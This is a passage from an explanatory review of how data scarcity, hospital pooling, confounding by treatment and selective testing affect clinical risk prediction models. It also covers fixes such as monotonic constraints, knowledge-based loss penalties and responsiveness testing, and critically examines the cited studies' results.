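Here $n_g$ is the number of training patients from the group, $n$ is the number from all groups together, and $p$ and $q$ are positive numbers that set how fast the error falls. The constant $\sigma_g^2$ sets the size of the error that only data from the group's own patients can reduce, and $\tau_g^2$ sets the size of the error that data from any patient helps to reduce. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains however much data is added. Suppose blood pressure affects the outcome equally in two groups, but one group has a higher baseline risk. Patients from both groups help to estimate the effect of blood pressure, but only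 a group's own patients help to estimate its baseline risk.

To see when adding severe cases stops helping, suppose the invented model that errs on 60% of severe patients was trained on 10,000 patients, 100 of them severe. Let $p = q = 1/2$, $\sigma_g^2 = 4$ and $\tau_g^2 = 5$, with a floor of 15%.

| Severe patients in training | All patients in training | Error that depends on severe patients | Error that depends on all patients | Floor | Total error for severe patients |
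|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 40.0% | 5.0% | 15% | 60.0% |
| 400 | 10,300 | 20.0% | 4.9% | 15% | 39.9% |
| 1,600 | 11,500 | 10.0% | 4.7% | 15% | 29.7% |
| 6,400 | 16,300 | 5.0% | 3.9% | 15% | 23.9% |
| 25,600 | 35,500 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 15% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 40.0% | 0.5% | 15% | 55.5% |

The first 300 extra severe patients reduce the error by 20 percentage points. The last 19,200 reduce it by less than four points, whereas a new variable that lowered the floor from 15% to 10% would reduce it by five. Adding 990,000 ordinary patients instead reduces the error by only 4.5 points, because the 40 points that depend on severe patients do not change.

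In this example, adding a few hundred patients brings nearly half of the achievable improvement, although Pias and colleagues call it infeasible to cover most of the possible minority cases with data. However, the example treats all severe patients as one kind. If data from patients who breathe too slowly doesn't improve the model's predictions for patients who breathe too fast, the model needs a few hundred of each.

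In real data, error can also fall much more slowly as patients from the group are added. With an exponent of 1/2, halving the part of the error that depends on the group takes four times as many of its patients. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to the error, measured as 1 minus the AUC, of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. For patients aged 55 and over, the exponent was 0.20, so halving that part of the error would take 32 times as many patients. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking such constants literally, because quite different values fit the data about equally well.

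The formula also implies that, if the groups differ only in size, average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power $1/(p+1)$. For severe patients who make up 1% of the population, with $p$ at 1/2, the best share is about 4.5%. Adding a patient to a small group reduces that group's error more than adding one to a large group reduces the large group's error, and up to a point this outweighs the small group's lower weight in the average. A developer who cares only about average error therefore has a reason to over-recruit severe patients.

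The skin-lesion experiment varied the share of photographs from older patients while keeping the total number fixed. Error over all patients rose sharply once that share fell below about 20%. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group had a very small share, but less than a better mix of photographs did.

Planning the mix in advance is harder. In a test on book reviews, Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, fitted the formula and used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower worst-group error than sampling the genres equally or by their natural shares. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

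### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates errors that adding more patients can remove from errors that it can't. Developers could train the same kind of model on many random training sets of the same size and take the models' majority vote for each patient.

- **Noise** is the error that the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs would still make. Only recording more about each patient reduces it, as with the missing hypoxia variable in the brain-injury data.
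- **Bias** is the error that arises where the majority vote differs from that best possible prediction. A straight line fitted to breathing rate has this problem, and a more flexible model or better-chosen inputs would reduce it.
- **Variance** is the error that arises because individual models differ from the majority vote, each having learned from a different sample. More patients reduce it.

With unlimited data the variance disappears, and the remaining bias and noise make up the floor.

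When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, variance lowers the error for patients whom most models trained on different samples get wrong, because the models that happen to disagree with the majority are right. Suppose that 60% of patients with very slow breathing die, and that a straight-line model usually predicts survival for them. If 30% of such models trained on small samples happen to predict death, the average error for these patients is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If all the models trained on large samples with the same mix of patients predict survival, the error rises to 60%.

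To estimate what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues trained models on subsamples of increasing size, fitted a falling curve to each group's error and extended it to larger samples. They first did this with census records, predicting whether people earned over $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in the share of high earners missed fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the extended curves put it at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The gap in false alarms would stay at about 8 points. Chen and colleagues concede that the extrapolation is shaky, because at practical sample sizes most of the error is the part that shrinks with more data, which makes the part that would remain hard to estimate.

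They then predicted death in hospital from clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a dataset from a Boston hospital. The model, a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words, had an AUC of 0.81. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the total, compared with 70.8% for White patients. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates although similar shares of them died (10.9% and 10.3%), so neither a group's share of the data nor its death rate explains the differences.

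As the training set grew, error fell in every group and seemed to level off, but only some of the gaps between groups narrowed. Chen and colleagues also looked for the kinds of illness with the widest gaps, and found that the error rate among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. They suggest collecting data on more such patients or recording more variables about each one, but the experiment doesn't show which would work.

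This evidence supports collecting more data in general more strongly than collecting data from the missing group in particular. Chen and colleagues enlarged the whole training set without changing its proportions. The skin-lesion experiment changed the size of each group, but it concerned diagnosis from photographs. Neither study recruited patients from an under-served group, retrained a prognostic model and showed that a measured gap had closed. The nearest practical success comes from facial recognition. Rolf and colleagues report that after an audit found high error rates for some groups, companies collected more images of those groups, which reduced the errors and often also raised overall accuracy.

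### Borrowing patients from twelve hospitals

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied what happens when a hospital that already trains on all its own records adds another hospital's. They took 1,500 stays for training and 400 for testing from each of the 12 hospitals in the eICU database with more than 2,000 usable stays. They predicted death with logistic regression, an LSTM and LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. They trained over 28,000 models, counting repetitions.

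They first trained a model on one hospital's patients and tested it on another's. Its predictions were usually, but not always, worse than those of a model trained on the target hospital's own patients. Training on hospital 199 instead of hospital 73 raised the AUC at hospital 73 by 0.06, but training on hospital 199 instead of hospital 338 lowered the AUC at hospital 338 by 0.04. Hospital 73 may have gained because its own data include so few deaths to learn from. Only 1.9% of its patients died, compared with 5% to 10% elsewhere, so its 1,500 training stays include fewer than 30 deaths.

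Adding another hospital's records to the target hospital's own data had mixed results too. With logistic regression, adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Hospitals whose data worked well as a replacement for the target's data also tended to work well as an addition to it, with a correlation of 0.47.

Shen and colleagues prove a lemma about when adding a hospital moves the training data further from the patients the model will serve. Roughly, this happens if the new hospital differs from those patients by some margin more than the enlarged training set does. The margin is needed because differences in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half of the target patients are over 65, but only 40% of the current training patients are. A second hospital of the same size, where 70% are over 65, is further from the target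 than the current data, yet adding it brings the share to 55%, which is closer. Adding an equally large hospital where 10% are over 65 would instead lower the share to 25%, which is further away.

In these experiments, the lemma doesn't show whether to add a hospital. The training data start with the target hospital's own patients, who differ from the target population only by chance, so almost any addition moves the data further from that population. The larger sample may or may not make up for this. A greater distance raises a theoretical upper limit on the error, but the actual error can still fall.

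Shen and colleagues decided which hospital to add by training a domain classifier, like that of Cai and colleagues, to distinguish a candidate hospital's patients from the target's using their inputs and outcomes. A candidate's score is the average probability, across its patients, that the classifier assigns to their being from the candidate hospital. A score near 0.5 means the two hospitals' patients look alike, and one near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.

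The score needs few patients, since scores computed from 50 patients correlated at 0.955 with those computed from 2,000. But it only weakly predicts the change in AUC. Their correlation was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between pairs of hospitals, and it was measured for swapping hospitals, not for adding them. The score still did better than comparing the hospitals' age, sex and race distributions or their death rates, none of which correlated significantly with the change.

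For two target hospitals, Shen and colleagues added data from the three closest hospitals by this score, the three furthest, or an equally large mixture from all the others. With logistic regression, training on hospital 199's data alone gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, the mixture left it at 0.842, and the three furthest lowered it to 0.826, despite quadrupling the training data. (The paper's sentence reporting these results calls both sets of three "worst", evidently by mistake.) The LSTM was less sensitive to which hospitals were added, and at hospital 443 even the three furthest improved it slightly.

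These differences are small for test sets of 400 stays. If 7% of the patients die, such a set contains 28 deaths, and the 95% margin of error around an AUC of 0.84 is about ±0.09. Comparing models on the same patients and averaging over repeated runs both improve precision, but a difference of 0.013 could still be due to chance.

The choice of hospitals also makes the explanation uncertain. Hospitals 167, 300 and 458 were the three closest to both targets, and hospitals 73 and 252 were among the three furthest from both. The explanation may be similarity to the target, or it may be that the three closest hospitals have data useful for any target, while hospital 73, with its few deaths, has little useful data. Distinguishing between these explanations would require targets whose closest hospitals differ.

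### When the worst-served group has a dozen patients

Shen and colleagues also compared accuracy across racial groups after adding the three closest hospitals.

| | Accuracy in the worst group, own data | With the three closest hospitals | Gap between best and worst group, own data | With the three closest hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 443 | 0.583 | 0.833 | 0.329 | 0.050 |
| Hospital 199 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.198 | 0.448 |

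The same method nearly closed the gap at hospital 443 but more than doubled it at hospital 199, where the overall AUC had improved. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably caused the bad result at hospital 199. Small samples could also explain the good result at hospital 443.

They don't give the sizes of the groups, but the worst groups may have had only 12 and 4 test patients, because to three decimals 0.583 and 0.833 are 7/12 and 10/12, and 0.750 and 0.500 are 3/4 and 2/4. If so, the large changes amount to three more correct predictions at one hospital and one fewer at the other. The 95% confidence interval is 28% to 85% for 7 out of 12, and 52% to 98% for 10 out of 12.

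This problem grows when a study reports the accuracy of its worst group. The smallest group's measured accuracy varies the most, so that group will often come last by chance even if the model serves everyone equally well. Any change to the model can then appear to help or badly harm that group.

### Models that learn to recognise the hospital

Pooling can also do harm when the samples are very large. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images, and nine diagnostic labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They trained a network on one collection and tested it on that collection and one other. Then they added training images from the second collection and tested again. They divided patients by hospital and by whether they had the disease, which gave four groups.

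In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding images from the extra hospital lowered accuracy in the worst of the four groups. Some of the benefit in the other comparisons came simply from having more images. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images constant, accuracy in the worst group fell in 51% of comparisons.

Their explanation starts with the difference in disease rates. In the Boston collection, 6.8% of images are labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Pooling the two therefore creates a spurious correlation between hospital and disease, like the one in the X-ray data that Yang and colleagues used, and a network can lower its training loss by predicting pneumonia more often for Boston images.

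Networks easily recognise the source of an image. Compton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the internal features of networks trained to detect disease. The classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals not in the network's training data, although the same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease. In another test, a network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, enlarged to full size, could still distinguish two of the collections from the other two 99.6% of the time.

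This shortcut should raise accuracy for sick patients and lower it for healthy patients at the hospital with more disease, and do the reverse at the hospital with less. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 comparisons with a decline. It fell more for pneumonia, which is hard to see, than for an enlarged heart, which is easier, because a network relies less on the shortcut when it can detect the disease from the image.

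An earlier study that Compton and colleagues cite found that pooling data from two hospitals improved average accuracy and AUC. That result and Compton and colleagues' finding can both be right. In a test set that mixes the two hospitals, identifying which hospital a patient came from improves the ranking, because patients from the hospital with more disease are more likely to be ill. This shortcut would not raise an AUC calculated separately for each hospital.

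Using an image's source to make predictions may not always be a mistake. If two hospitals' patients differ in risk, a model that takes this into account is better calibrated at both. It does harm when a third hospital uses the model, or when the rates differ only because the hospitals label their images differently. Thresholds that were too high may also explain part of the measured decline. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was 16%, which suggests that the networks seldom predicted pneumonia. Lower thresholds might have recovered some of the missed cases.

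One repair is to make disease equally common in both sources by discarding healthy patients from the one with less disease. This improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but the balanced pair beat a single hospital in only 33 of them. Where plain pooling had helped, balancing made things worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful images. With the total number of images held constant, balanced pooling did worse than a single hospital in 16% of comparisons. Balancing does not guarantee an improvement. It removes the link between hospital and disease in the data as a whole, but the two can remain linked among images that the network represents similarly.

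### Taking a model to other hospitals

Pooling several hospitals is also supposed to produce models that work elsewhere. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) tested this in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, using eICU data and a logistic regression with the inputs of an established severity score. They first trained on one hospital and tested on another. The median AUC was 0.801 and the median calibration slope was 0.853. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. Hospital 73 had the most patients, but models trained there transferred badly, with a median fall of 0.087 in AUC.

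They then pooled hospitals into four regions of the United States, training on one region and testing on another. The median AUC was almost the same, at 0.804, but the slope improved to 0.968. But the regional models were trained on 5,000 patients and the single-hospital models on 1,631, so the larger sample may explain the improvement.

Singh and colleagues also compared the share of deaths missed among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with the share missed among everyone else. The median gap was about 9 percentage points between single hospitals and 4 points between regions. They conclude that pooling doesn't remove the disparity, but it isn't clear that pooling even reduced it. They measured the size of the gap but not its direction, so chance differences count as disparities, and the larger regional samples alone would shrink a purely random gap of 9 points to about 5.

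Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. When a model from one hospital was used at another, its calibration tended to be worse the more the two hospitals' patients differed, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery followed by chemotherapy. Good calibration at one outside hospital may therefore mean only that its patients resemble the original ones.

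The correlation is not very surprising, because the measure of difference includes the outcome. A model from a hospital where cancer often returns will overstate the risk at a hospital where it seldom does. A hospital choosing among published models should therefore prefer one developed on patients with a similar rate of recurrence.

Bertsimas and colleagues propose using only summary figures when developers can't get other hospitals' records. They sort the training patients into bands of predicted risk and compare the share in each band with the share expected from a meta-analysis, which pools many published studies. They then give more weight to patients in under-represented bands. This improved calibration in most settings and barely changed discrimination.

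These weights can't fully correct for conditional shift, although they are presented as doing so. Two patients with the same inputs have the same predicted risk and so get the same weight, whatever their outcomes. The weights therefore change the mix of patients but keep the training hospital's relation between inputs and outcome.

Hospitals also differ in how often staff take measurements. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders more tests, so the number and timing of measurements help to predict death. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital and tested them on later patients from the same hospital and on patients from 204 other hospitals in eICU.

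| Information in the model | AUC, later patients in Boston | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Also trends, extremes and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Also timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Information about how a patient's condition had changed was useful everywhere. Information about when staff had measured it was useful only in Boston.

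Pike then added the 21,682 later Boston patients, which nearly quadrupled the training set, but measurement patterns still brought no clear benefit at the other hospitals. Pike also trained on 7,762 patients from the many hospitals in eICU, the same number as in the original training set but with more varied measurement habits. This time, measurement patterns did bring a benefit in both sets of Boston patients. The differences are small and Pike ran this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating. It suggests that when measurement habits vary, adding hospitals to the training data helps more than adding patients.

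Borrowing data from other hospitals is sometimes impossible because those hospitals don't record the same things. *Explainable Machine Learning for Prediction of Future High-Severity States* (Akpolat and Çelik, 2026) used the first ten APACHE-II scores of 844 patients who were fed through a vein to predict whether the eleventh would be 20 or more. APACHE-II scores rate how ill an intensive-care patient is from vital signs, laboratory results, age and chronic illness. The AUC was 0.921 on held-out patients from the same institution.

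This result badly needs testing on outside data. The most recent score alone had an AUC of only 0.553, hardly better than guessing, although one would expect a patient's severity to be similar from one assessment to the next. Akpolat and Çelik could not test their main model on eICU because it has neither an equivalent series of APACHE-II scores nor an equivalent outcome. For the same reason, nobody could add eICU patients to the model's training set, however many severe cases the database holds.

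## A bladder cancer model that rated worse disease as lower risk

A model can underestimate the risk from severe disease even when many patients in its training data have it. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict bladder cancer recurrence from 18 inputs. They used the records of 435 patients from BOXIT, a British trial in bladder cancer that had not grown into the muscle. The cancer came back in 153 of them (35.2%). In most cases, changing a patient's recorded tumour stage to a more advanced one lowered the predicted risk.

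The model had reproduced a pattern in its data. Doctors regard tumours that have grown into the layer beneath the bladder's lining (stage T1) and carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive cancer, as more advanced than tumours confined to the lining (Ta). Yet in this trial the cancer came back in 45.1% of the 204 Ta patients, 28.4% of the 183 T1 patients and 18.8% of the 48 with carcinoma in situ. The failure looks like the one that Pias and colleagues found in intensive care, but advanced tumours weren't rare here, so adding more patients with them may not fix it.

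### Why the usual checks missed it

The model's AUC was 0.718, which is respectable for this task. The model overstated risk somewhat, and a routine recalibration corrected that but not the reversal. Neither the AUC nor the calibration check could have revealed the reversal, because both compare predictions with the outcomes of other patients from the same trial. In that group, too, patients with more advanced tumours had fewer recurrences, so a low predicted risk for a T1 patient counted as accurate.

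The third check was SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. A tumour's stage, for example, might add two points of risk for one patient and subtract one for another. Researchers usually publish a plot of the ten inputs with the largest contributions. Stage and carcinoma in situ were not among the ten, and the plot looked sensible.

Abbas and colleagues found the reversal with what they call a counterfactual direction test. They chose seven inputs for which established risk systems give the expected direction of the effect on risk. For each patient, they changed one of these inputs at a time to the next-worse value found in the trial, kept everything else fixed, and recorded whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this for 50 models trained on different subsets of the patients.

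| Input made worse | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The reversal was easier to find than the paper suggests. Anyone who tabulated recurrence by stage would have seen it before training a model. A logistic regression on the same inputs gave carcinoma in situ a negative weight in all 50 runs. The reversal is visible even in the SHAP contributions if one checks their sign as well as their size. The correlation between a patient's stage and the contribution of stage was −0.85.

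The test is more useful for finding errors that a simple table would miss. In the raw data, patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as expected, but adding tumours still lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of the tests. Abbas and colleagues consider this decisive evidence that the model did more than copy an unusual group of patients, but chance could also explain it. By a standard sample-size formula that they cite, a model with 18 inputs needs 1,454 patients. This model was trained on 435, and a flexible model trained on so few will have random dips in its risk curves. More patients would probably smooth out many of those dips, but the reversal for stage is a different problem.

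### Confounding by treatment

Abbas and colleagues think that doctors treated advanced cancers more aggressively and that the treatment prevented recurrences. An invented example with 2,000 patients shows how this can turn an association around:

| Recurrences | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 360 of 900 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
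| Severe disease | 60 of 100 (60%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

Severe disease recurs more often than milder disease under either treatment. But nine in ten patients with severe disease received the intensive treatment, so as a group they had fewer recurrences than patients with milder disease. A model that includes severity but not treatment will therefore predict a risk five points lower for severe disease.

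More records of the same kind only make this estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to −1 points with 1,000 patients in each group, and from −5.4 to −4.6 with 100,000 in each. The estimate converges on −5, but the effect of severity among patients with the same treatment is +10 or +20. Oversampling severe patients doesn't help either, because there would still be nine intensively treated patients for every one on standard treatment.

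Recording the treatment helps because a model can then compare patients who had the same treatment. This requires some severe patients who had the standard treatment, and here there are 100. If doctors had treated every severe patient intensively, no number of records from that hospital would show how such patients do on the standard treatment. Getting that data would require withholding intensive treatment from some severe patients, as a randomised trial might.

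The 33% prediction can be right or wrong depending on how a hospital uses it. If doctors keep treating patients as before, it is well calibrated and useful for planning check-ups. If they use it to decide who needs the intensive treatment, they will favour the mild patients, and severe patients moved to the standard treatment will have a recurrence rate of 60%. Using the model would then have caused a conditional shift.

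The first well-known case of this kind was a pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because doctors gave them more aggressive care. Abbas and colleagues point out that the researchers noticed this only because they could read each input's effect directly from the model, which nobody can do with XGBoost.

### What the bladder cancer study leaves open

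Abbas and colleagues don't claim to have shown confounding by treatment, and BOXIT has no measure of treatment intensity that is independent enough of severity to test for it. They did test whether the pattern came from leaving out 37 patients who had no recurrence but whom the trial had followed for less than two years. With those patients included, higher stage was still associated with a lower rate of recurrence, 0.59 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.77).

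They conclude from this that selection bias is ruled out, which goes too far. The trial admitted only patients at intermediate or high risk. Low-risk bladder cancer is always stage Ta, so the admission rules excluded the Ta patients with the best prognosis but no T1 patients. That alone would raise the recurrence rate among the remaining Ta patients. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model's inputs include the number of tumours and earlier recurrences, which account for some of the difference between low-risk Ta patients and the rest.

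The expectation that worse disease means higher risk may also be partly wrong for these patients. Abbas and colleagues cite an analysis of patients on long-term treatment with BCG, a bacterial preparation that doctors put into the bladder, in which the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predicted further recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. A model of recurrence might therefore be about right to ignore stage, but it would still be wrong to rate a higher stage as lower risk.

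Ten times as many patients from the same kind of trial would not show which of these explanations is right. If the estimate stayed at 0.59, its confidence interval would narrow to roughly 0.54 to 0.64. A second British trial, PHOTO, already shows the same pattern, with fewer recurrences among T1 than Ta patients.

### Outcomes recorded only for patients whom doctors tested

Doctors' choice of whom to test can also reverse an association before any treatment begins. Missing results for untested patients, known as the selective labels problem, usually leave a group with too few usable records. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes a worse effect that arises when the disease includes cases that cannot be detected from the model's input.

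Their example is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show up clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), while others may leave it normal. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube to the heart's arteries. When they do this invasive test on a patient with a normal ECG, it is usually because something else alarmed them, such as the symptoms or a blood result.

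Suppose 10% of patients have a hidden form of the disease, regardless of their ECG result, and another 30% of those with an abnormal ECG have a visible form. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 90% of those with the hidden form, who have alarming symptoms, and 5% of the rest.

| | Diseased, all patients | Diseased, tested patients | Diseased, untested patients |
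|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 10% | 67% | 1% |
| Abnormal ECG | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A model trained on the tested patients will correctly learn that, among them, those with a normal ECG are at higher risk. It will rank nearly everyone in the wrong order when applied to untested patients. Testing more patients by the same rules would not change these percentages.

Schubert and colleagues looked for this effect in emergency patients at an American hospital, where 2,437 visits led to catheterisation and 65,854 led to no heart test. They trained three ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery, and the AUCs in that group were 0.740 to 0.770. They had no diagnosis for the untested patients, so they tested the models against serious heart events within 30 days instead. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

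They then trained a separate model for each form of the disease on Chinese patients who had all undergone catheterisation. The models for three kinds of heart attack still had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested Americans. The model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a serious event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

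Selective testing may not explain all of the reversal. The main comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, and the unstable-angina model ranked patients in the wrong order for 30-day events even among those who were catheterised, with an AUC of 0.402. Unstable angina is by definition a coronary syndrome without measurable damage to the heart muscle. A model trained to detect it may partly have learned to identify patients who were not having a heart attack. It would then give low scores to those in most danger even if doctors tested everybody.

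The mechanism is easier to isolate in simulation. Schubert and colleagues simulated a disease in which 70% of cases were invisible to the model. The model's AUC among untested patients was 0.378. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones, using only the model's input, did not change the AUC. Weights that also used the hidden symptom behind the doctors' testing decisions raised it to 0.638. Training the model only on the visible form of the disease did equally well. That method requires labels that distinguish the two forms, but no knowledge of why doctors tested some patients and not others.

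### Constraints on the direction of risk

If training on the records doesn't produce the right relationship between disease severity and risk, developers can impose it. A monotonic constraint prevents the predicted risk from falling as an input gets worse. With this constraint, XGBoost rejects any split that would give the patients with the worse value a lower risk.

Abbas and colleagues constrained the seven inputs they had tested and changed nothing else. The model then had no violations in the direction test, as the constraint guarantees. The AUC rose from 0.718 to 0.723, a difference well within chance variation. But the constraint did not make the model assign higher risk to more advanced stages. Among the 18 inputs, stage fell to 17th in importance and carcinoma in situ to last. Abbas and colleagues accept this because they consider a model with no stage effect safer than one with a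 reversed effect.

In the invented treatment example, a model with severity constrained cannot predict a lower risk for severe patients than for mild ones, so the closest it can get to 38% and 33% is 35.5% for both. That removes the reversal, but the constraint sets only the direction of the effect, so the prediction is still too low for severe patients on standard treatment, 60% of whom would have a recurrence.

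A reversal can also remain in an input that nobody constrained, which is why Abbas and colleagues removed composite scores that encode stage. But their test changes one input at a time, so it can't detect a reversal spread across several correlated inputs.

The bladder cancer dataset was small. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried constraints with far more patients. They predicted ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer and asked five clinicians which inputs should always lower it. From the answers, they chose nine inputs, including age, stage and the level of PSA (a blood marker). To draw a curve for an input, they set it to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each value.

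With 68,345 training patients, the unconstrained curves for stage, PSA and one measure of tumour grade still went up and down instead of steadily falling. This happened both where patients were plentiful and where they were few, so a shortage of data can't be the whole cause. Vallon and colleagues emphasise underspecification, meaning that many models fit the data about equally well and nothing in ordinary training favours the medically plausible ones. The AUC was 0.77 with or without constraints, which improved it only in training sets of 100 or 200 patients, where the added knowledge made up for scarce data.

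The choice between the two models matters for individual patients, even though their AUCs are equal. As Vallon and colleagues enlarged the training set to 8,000, the average difference between the two models' predictions shrank at first and then levelled off above zero.

Monotonic constraints suit cancer stage because a higher stage should never mean lower risk. But both slow and fast breathing are dangerous, so constraining breathing rate in either direction would give a flexible model the same problem as a straight line in logistic regression. As with logistic regression, developers can fix this by using separate inputs for slow and fast breathing and requiring risk to rise with each. They then have to decide where the normal range ends, and the model can't learn from differences within it.

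### Losses that contain medical knowledge

A softer approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Pias (2025), in *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies*, a doctoral dissertation that continues the intensive-care tests, uses a U-shaped risk curve for each vital sign. If $z_i$ is the distance of sign $i$ from its ideal value, in standard deviations, the expected risk is $u_i = a_i z_i^2 + b_i$. For a patient with predicted risk $p$, the loss is

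$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda \sum_i w_i\,(p-u_i)^2$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ and $w_i$ set the strength of the penalty. Unlike a constraint, the penalty can represent danger at both extremes, and the data can overrule it.

The penalty can make a good prediction worse, as the dissertation's own worked example shows. The model predicted a 70% risk for a patient with a systolic pressure of 200 and a glucose of 300, who died. The formula gives expected risks of 26% from the pressure and 33% from the glucose, so the penalty pulls the prediction down towards 29%. Because each sign's expected risk serves as a target for the whole prediction, normal signs will pull down the predicted risk of a patient with one extreme sign.

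Pias set the constants by hand, because the medical literature has no agreed figures for how risk rises with each sign. The results for the LSTM, the network that reads 48 hours of records, were:

| | Original LSTM | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructed patients** | | |
| Deaths detected, glucose tests | 0% | 94% |
| Deaths detected, systolic pressure tests | 8% | 97% |
| **All real test patients** | | |
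| AUC | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Deaths detected | 58% | 65% |
| Predicted deaths that were real | 40% | 26% |
| **Real patients with critically high glucose** | | |
| Deaths detected | 73% | 100% |
| Survivors correctly identified | 80% | 4% |

The improvement on constructed patients is weak evidence that the model got better, because the penalty trains it to predict high risk for the same cases that the tests label as deaths. The model's ranking of real patients became clearly worse.

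The retrained model detected every death among patients with high glucose by flagging nearly everyone in the group. The group contained 65 patients who died and, judging by the published percentages, about 215 who survived. The retrained model found 17 more of the deaths than the original but raised roughly 160 more false alarms. Pias reasonably argues that missing a patient in crisis is often worse than a false alarm in intensive care, but lowering the original model's threshold would also have found more deaths. The original model ranked these patients far better, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.64 for the retrained model.

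The original model detected none of the constructed patients with abnormal glucose, but it detected 73% of deaths among real patients with critically high glucose and 67% among those who breathed too slowly. Some of these real patients may have spent only part of the 48 hours in the critical zone, but the difference is probably because real patients in danger have other abnormal signs too. The model's failure to respond to high glucose therefore seems to affect mostly patients with no other abnormal signs, who are very rare.

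Data on patients with low glucose, however, really are scarce. The test set had only two such patients, too few to judge either model, and a training set with the same proportion would have about nine.

Pias also supplied the knowledge as extra inputs without changing the loss, and the risk curves barely moved.

For early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Pias averaged an XGBoost model's output with a score from established rules about platelets, bilirubin and creatinine. The model alone detected 71% of cases, and 71% of its alarms were correct. Giving equal weight to stepwise rules raised detection to 75%, apparently the 4% improvement reported in the dissertation's abstract, but reduced the share of correct alarms to 26%. No mixture had a higher AUC than the model alone, and the rules alone did no better than guessing.

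### Testing the response and filtering patients first

Developers can leave a model as it is and measure how it responds to changes. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, offer a way to build more realistic changes than those in the single-sign tests. They define responsiveness as the probability that a feasible change in the inputs produces a chosen output, and estimate it like this:

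1. State which inputs can change and in which direction, which of them must change together, and what further changes usually follow.
2. Draw many random changes that obey these rules.
3. Run the model on each altered case and count how often it gives the chosen output.

If the chosen output is an alert, a tester needs at least 299 draws, none of which triggers an alert, to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of feasible changes would trigger one. The method treats the model as a black box, so it works for any kind of model.

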